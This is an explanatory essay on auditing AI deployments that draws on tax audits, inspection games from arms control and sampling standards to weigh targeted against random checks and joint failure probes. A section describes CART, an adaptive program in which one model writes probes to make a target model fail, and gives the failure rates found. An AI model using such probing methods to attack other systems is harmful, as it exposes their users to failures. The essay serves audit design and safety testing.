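Chosen probes are better than random tests for finding large losses when the auditor has some idea where to look. In the deployment of 10,000 components, a single random test has one chance in 10,000 of reaching the hub with 2,000 dependents, but an auditor who knows which component is the hub can start there. Knowledge helps even more with combinations, because an auditor who learns that a model and its backup share one set of credentials can test that pair directly instead of searching among millions of pairs. However, chosen probes reveal little about how common flaws are, and they work badly if the auditor's map of the deployment is wrong or an adversary can predict them.

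### Tests that learn from earlier failures

A tester can use early results to choose later probes, even without a good map. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for language models and AI agents. One model, the Challenger, writes a probe. The Target responds, and a third model, the Judge, decides whether the response is a failure.

The program covers 12 kinds of risk. After trying each kind once, it usually picks the next by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each kind from a distribution based on that kind's results so far, then tests the kind with the highest number. If 5 of 20 probes of one kind have produced failures, the numbers drawn for it average 0.27. The average is 0.05 if none of the 20 has produced a failure, and 0.5 for an untested kind. The program therefore keeps returning to known weaknesses but still sometimes tests risks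 it has probed less.

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the Target, Kimi K2.6, failed on between 0% and 5.5% of a fixed set of test prompts, depending on the Judge. It failed on between 8% and 77% of adaptive probes, depending on the Judge and on the Challenger that wrote the probes. The Challenger mattered more than the Judge. Probes written by GPT-5.5 produced failures 58% of the time on average, compared with 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In separate tests of tool-using agents, fixed prompts revealed almost no failures, while adaptive probes revealed many in every model.

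Part of this gap comes from the method, because a program that returns to weak spots will record a higher failure rate than one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not show how often failures occur in real deployments. In their main comparison, the program rewrites the prompts as well as choosing among risks, so the gain may not come only from learning. By Kaur's measure of discrimination, even a 77% failure rate would be no evidence against a model if the same probes made acceptable models fail just as often.

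### Why tax inspectors use both methods

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers at random and others because it suspects them. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference. Each year the agency divides taxpayers into groups and draws about 15,000 returns at random from within them. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, and the agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, recently $441 billion. Other audits target returns that a scoring system rates as likely to need a large correction. The agency doesn't use the targeted audits to estimate underreported income, because they would make it look more common than it is.

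The random audits also improve the targeting by providing training data for the scoring system. Similarly, if a random check of an AI deployment finds a component with unexpectedly many dependents, the auditor could correct the map and look for others like it.

Random audits, though, burden people who have paid what they owe. Henderson and colleagues therefore used data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether the same audits could both collect money and measure evasion. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of evasion. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias. Their own method gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and records every return's chance. It removes the bias and collects a similar amount, although its estimates vary more from one audit to the next.

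The correction works by dividing each result by the chance of selecting it. Suppose an auditor of the 10,000 components always tests the hub and picks 499 of the other 9,999 at random. The plain average of the 500 losses would be 5, far above the true 1.2. But the hub had a 100% chance of selection, so it should count once, while each of the others had a chance of about 5% and should count about 20 times. The corrected estimate is

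(2,001 + 499 × 1 × 9,999/499) / 10,000 = 1.2.

No such correction is possible for components that had no chance of selection. An auditor who tests only chosen components can report results for those components but has no statistical basis for an estimate about the rest.

### Incomplete maps and predictable lists

An auditor can't aim a probe at a component they don't know exists, and a random sample from their list of known components will miss it too. Financial auditors have a similar problem. *AS 2315*, a US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of listed companies, warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor might sample shipping documents instead of the sales ledger.

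Auditors of an AI deployment could similarly compare the map with network traffic, cloud bills and access logs. These might reveal a component such as Trivy, the security scanner through which attackers probably reached LiteLLM.

A good map can also make an audit predictable. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied American air-quality monitors that run on a fixed schedule, one day in six. Satellite data showed that the air in the monitored areas was significantly worse on the other five days. Polluters were briefly cutting emissions, especially when their city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

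*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which some police stations kept their drink-driving checkpoint at the best location and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect because drivers learned to avoid them. In a registry entry for the same experiment, Banerjee (2017) reports that the best policy would put half of all checks on roads where the police expected less offending.

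If an AI audit usually checks the same components, a company that wants a good report could tidy those up and neglect the others. An intruder who learns which components are checked could tamper with something else. If accidents are the only concern, the auditor loses nothing by being predictable, because a cloud region doesn't become more likely to fail when nobody is checking it.

### Inspection games

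Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the United States was considering how to verify arms-control treaties. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling theory assumes that nobody has interfered with the items, so Dresher used game theory to work out how the inspector should respond when the other side might interfere to avoid detection.

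Models of this kind became known as inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) reports that early studies concentrated on a nuclear test ban, and that work from 1968 to about 1985 dealt mainly with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later work dealt with newer agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes quality control and random accidents from the field because neither involves a strategic adversary.

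A game with two sites shows why the auditor should be unpredictable. Suppose an intruder can tamper with either a gateway, which would disable 300 components, or a filter, which would disable 100. The auditor has time to check only one of them, and a check always detects tampering before it does harm. The table gives the number of components lost.

| | Intruder attacks the gateway | Intruder attacks the filter |
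|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks the gateway | 0 | 100 |
| Auditor checks the filter | 300 | 0 |

If the auditor always checks the gateway, the intruder will attack the filter and the loss will be 100. If the auditor tosses a fair coin, the intruder will attack the gateway, with an expected loss of 150. The best policy is to check the gateway with a probability p that makes both attacks equally attractive:

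300(1 − p) = 100p, so p = 3/4.

The expected loss is then 75 whichever site the intruder chooses. This holds even if the intruder knows the odds, as long as they don't know the result of the draw.

The intruder's best reply is also to choose at random, targeting the gateway only one time in four. The auditor should still check the gateway most of the time, because those checks make it an unattractive target, so they can be useful even when the auditor finds nothing.

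*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports a similar rule from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort into places where violations are more profitable. In that analysis, unlike in the two-site game, violations are also concentrated in those places.

Randomizing makes little difference when one site matters far more than the others. If the losses at two sites were 2,001 and 1, the auditor should check the site with the larger loss 99.95% of the time. Likewise, in the full deployment, where the auditor has 500 checks and an intruder can tamper with any one of the 10,000 components, the auditor should check the hub almost every time and give each of the others about a 5% chance. An auditor facing an adversary should therefore check the known hub and choose most of the remaining checks at random.

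### Announcing the odds but not the dates

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's original game as one played over multiple periods, in which the inspected side can see each inspection and count how many remain. In the simplest case, the inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the other side can cheat once. The other side gains one point if it cheats successfully and loses one if it is caught.

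Here the inspector should inspect on the first day with a probability of only 1/3, because after a first-day inspection the other side knows it can cheat safely on the second. With these odds, the other side gains 1/3 of a point on average whether it cheats on the first day or waits to see if the inspection happens that day.

If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely. An inspector with m inspections over n periods then inspects in the first period with probability m/n. Von Stengel also showed that the best inspection probabilities stay the same when the other side can cheat several times for different rewards, if each penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know whether any cheating has already gone undetected.

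An inspector can sometimes do better by announcing the odds of an inspection and committing to them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. In von Stengel's version, each side prefers honest behaviour to a detected violation. The inspector uses a device such as a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, with odds that leave the other side nothing to gain by cheating. The other side then behaves legally while inspections remain, but cheats once they run out. An auditor with an annual budget should therefore not let the company know when the last check of the year is over.

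Avenhaus calculates that ticket inspections deter fare dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors would have to check one passenger in 20. In practice, fines covered only about half the cost of Munich's inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them.

Penalties work better on companies than on intruders. A company may lose a contract if an auditor catches it hiding a component, but an intruder in another country may lose nothing except access. Against intruders, an audit is useful mainly for finding the tampering early.

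### When to concentrate effort on one site

An auditor must also decide how thoroughly to examine each site. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, asked how an inspector should divide limited resources between two countries when an inspection can miss a violation. The best division depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort.

Suppose the inspector has ten days to divide between two countries. If detection is convex, meaning that each extra day adds more than the one before, the chance of catching a violation in a country might be 25% after five days there and 100% after ten. Spending five days in each country gives a 25% chance of catching a violation, whichever country it is in. Choosing one country at random and spending all ten days there gives a 50% chance, so the inspector should concentrate on one country.

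If detection is concave, each extra day of inspection adds less to the chance of detection. Five days might then give a 71% chance and ten days 100%. Splitting the time gives a 71% chance in both countries, while concentrating on one still gives 50%, so the inspector should spread the effort evenly. Avenhaus and Kilgour add that fixed rules for distributing inspections can waste a lot of effort. In AI audits, one such rule might be that every supplier must receive the same number of hours.

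Their model assumes that the inspected parties are independent. Components of one deployment are not, but the distinction between concave and convex returns is still useful. Searching for known software flaws probably has concave returns, since a quick scan finds the obvious ones and later hours find fewer. Joint probes can have strongly convex returns. If a deployment collapses only when 300 neighbouring components fail, switching off 300 in one place reveals the collapse, while switching off 30 in each of ten places reveals nothing.

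### Random starting points for joint probes

An auditor can therefore choose a component at random and concentrate the test around it, switching it off with its nearest neighbours and recording how many other components stop. The test needs a simulation or a staging copy (a separate copy of the deployment for experiments). After each run, the auditor resets the simulation or copy and tests a larger group around the same component, until the system breaks or the group is larger than any intruder could plausibly reach.

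Doubling the group each time takes only ten tests to go from 1 component to 512. If the critical size were 300, the deployment would survive the loss of 256 components and collapse at 512. Four more tests, each halving the remaining range, would locate the critical size to within 16 components. The auditor should also switch off equally large groups of scattered components. If the deployment survives losing scattered components but not the same number of neighbouring ones, the danger comes from the concentration of failures and not just from their number.

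The auditor needs to define "neighbour" before the test begins. Two components in the same cloud region may use different gateways, while two in distant regions may both be exposed by one stolen password because the same administrator account controls them. The auditor may have to repeat the test with several definitions, since each represents a different kind of incident.

One random start is enough only if the deployment is equally vulnerable everywhere, as Berezin and colleagues' lattices roughly are. If only 10% of starting points lead to a collapse, ten random starts will miss them all about 35% of the time, and the auditor would need 29 starts to reduce that to 5%. Ten starts without a collapse are compatible with up to 26% of starting points being dangerous. Adding a few starts at places that look weak on the map would also help, because an intruder may be able to choose where to begin.

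A simulation is cheaper than a staging copy but includes only the dependencies someone put into it. A staging copy can reveal forgotten dependencies, though it may lack the real system's traffic. In either case, the test should continue through the recovery, as the us-east-1 outage showed.

### A procedure for the whole audit

Financial auditing already has rules for combining chosen and random checks. Under AS 2315, an auditor examines every item that is too risky to leave to sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and samples from the rest. The auditor then uses the sample to estimate the total error only in the group it was drawn from, and adds the errors found in the items examined individually. If a risk depends on two or more controls working together, the auditor must evaluate them as a single procedure.

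An audit of an AI deployment could follow the same pattern:

1. Map the dependencies and access rights, including spares and shared credentials, and compare the map with traffic, bills and logs.
2. Examine every known hub, both for flaws and for what stops when it fails.
3. Run joint probes on groups that share a region, a gateway or a model version, including some groups chosen at random.
4. Draw a random sample from the remaining components, after the company has handed over its list and can no longer prepare for the selection.
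5. Report the average loss and the largest loss separately, and state how large a joint failure the audit tested.

The last step matters because a single score would hide the difference between many small problems and one very large one. The audit should name the component or group that caused the largest loss, so that the operator can add a spare or separate the credentials. The average for single failures should exclude losses from joint probes, because the auditor made many components fail at once.

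### Dividing 500 checks

In the earlier example, the auditor spent all 500 checks on a random sample of the 10,000 components. Suppose the auditor instead examines the 100 components with the most dependents on the map, divides the other 9,900 into 330 groups of 30 neighbours, and switches off ten randomly chosen groups. That leaves 100 checks for a random sample of the remaining 9,600 components.

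| | 500 random checks | 100 hubs, 10 groups of 30 and 100 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of testing the hub if the map shows it | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of testing the hub if the map doesn't show it | 5% | About 4% |
| Upper limit on the flaw rate if the random sample is clean | About 0.6% | About 3% of the remainder |
| Joint failures tested | None | 10 |

If the map shows the hub, the auditor now gets both the average loss and the largest loss right. The hub has a loss of 2,001, and each of the other 99 components on the list has a loss of one. The random sample has an average loss of one, which the auditor projects onto the 9,900 components outside the list. The overall average is (2,001 + 99 + 9,900) / 10,000 = 1.2, and the largest loss is 2,001.

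If the map doesn't show the hub, the audit has a 4% chance of testing it, all from the 400 checks outside the list and three quarters from the joint probes. Switching off a group that contains the hub would bring down 2,030 components, and the auditor would then have to switch off the group's members one at a time to find out which was responsible. In the other 96% of such audits, the auditor would miss the hub and still report an average and a largest loss of one.

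If there is more than about a 1% chance that the hub is on the list, the auditor is more likely to test it with this division than with 500 random checks, so the map doesn't have to be very good.

The drawback is a looser limit on the number of flawed components. After a clean random sample of 100, there could be about 280 flawed components among the 9,600, whereas a clean sample of 500 allowed no more than 58 in the whole deployment. The ten group tests don't tighten this limit, because switching a component off doesn't show whether someone has tampered with it. A regulator who mainly wants to know how many components are out of date should therefore put more effort into random checks.

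The groups may also be too small. The deployment that collapses only after losing 300 neighbours would survive the loss of any of the ten groups of 30, but switching off a single group of 300 would reveal the problem with the same number of checks. Counting each component as one check can overstate the effort of testing large groups, since an auditor with a staging copy may be able to switch off an entire region with one command. The auditor could then keep the ten starting points and enlarge the group at each.

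The figures 100, 300 and 100 are only illustrative. An operator with an accurate map might use more checks on groups, while one with a poor map might put more into random checks and improving the map. Over several audits, the operator can see how often random checks find important components that the map missed, and adjust the division accordingly.

### Who could test several companies together?

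An operator can run joint probes on a copy of its own deployment, but it usually can't switch off a supplier's systems or see which other customers depend on them. For example, a hospital can block its chatbot's connection to a hosted model to find out what stops working, but it can't find out whether its backup provider would cope if 600 other customers switched to it on the same day.

Large suppliers are in a better position to test what happens when they fail. A cloud provider knows which customers use each region, and a model provider knows who still sends requests to an old version. Either could arrange a short, announced interruption for customers who volunteer, and count how many services keep working. But a provider may not want to publish the result, and it can't see whether a customer's backup depends on the same third company as it does. The pooled tests in European finance bring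 several customers of one supplier together, but the testers look for ways to break into systems and don't normally test what happens when the supplier fails.

A public body could look across suppliers. The PCAOB is a partial model, because it inspects the work of many competing audit firms. Its *2025 Inspection Procedures* describes how it combines risk-based and random selection to choose which audits to review. The firms can't influence the choice, and the PCAOB annually inspects those that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies. It also warns readers not to treat its reports as a balanced report card, a sensible warning for any inspection that concentrates on likely problems.

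However, PCAOB inspectors review finished work. They rely on the audit firm's records and public disclosures, and have no direct access to the audited company's books. An AI inspectorate with similar powers could compare audits but couldn't run joint probes. To run them, it would need the right to ask operators which region, gateway and model version each service uses, and whether each has a tested spare. It could then combine the answers to simulate the failure of a shared component without interrupting any live service.

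In Britain, financial regulators come closest to having such powers, because they can require banks to map their dependencies and supervise any supplier that the Treasury designates as critical. The outside auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire by 31 December would have to share their findings to do anything similar. Whoever builds a combined map will have to protect it, since an intruder could use it to find the components whose failure would do the most harm.
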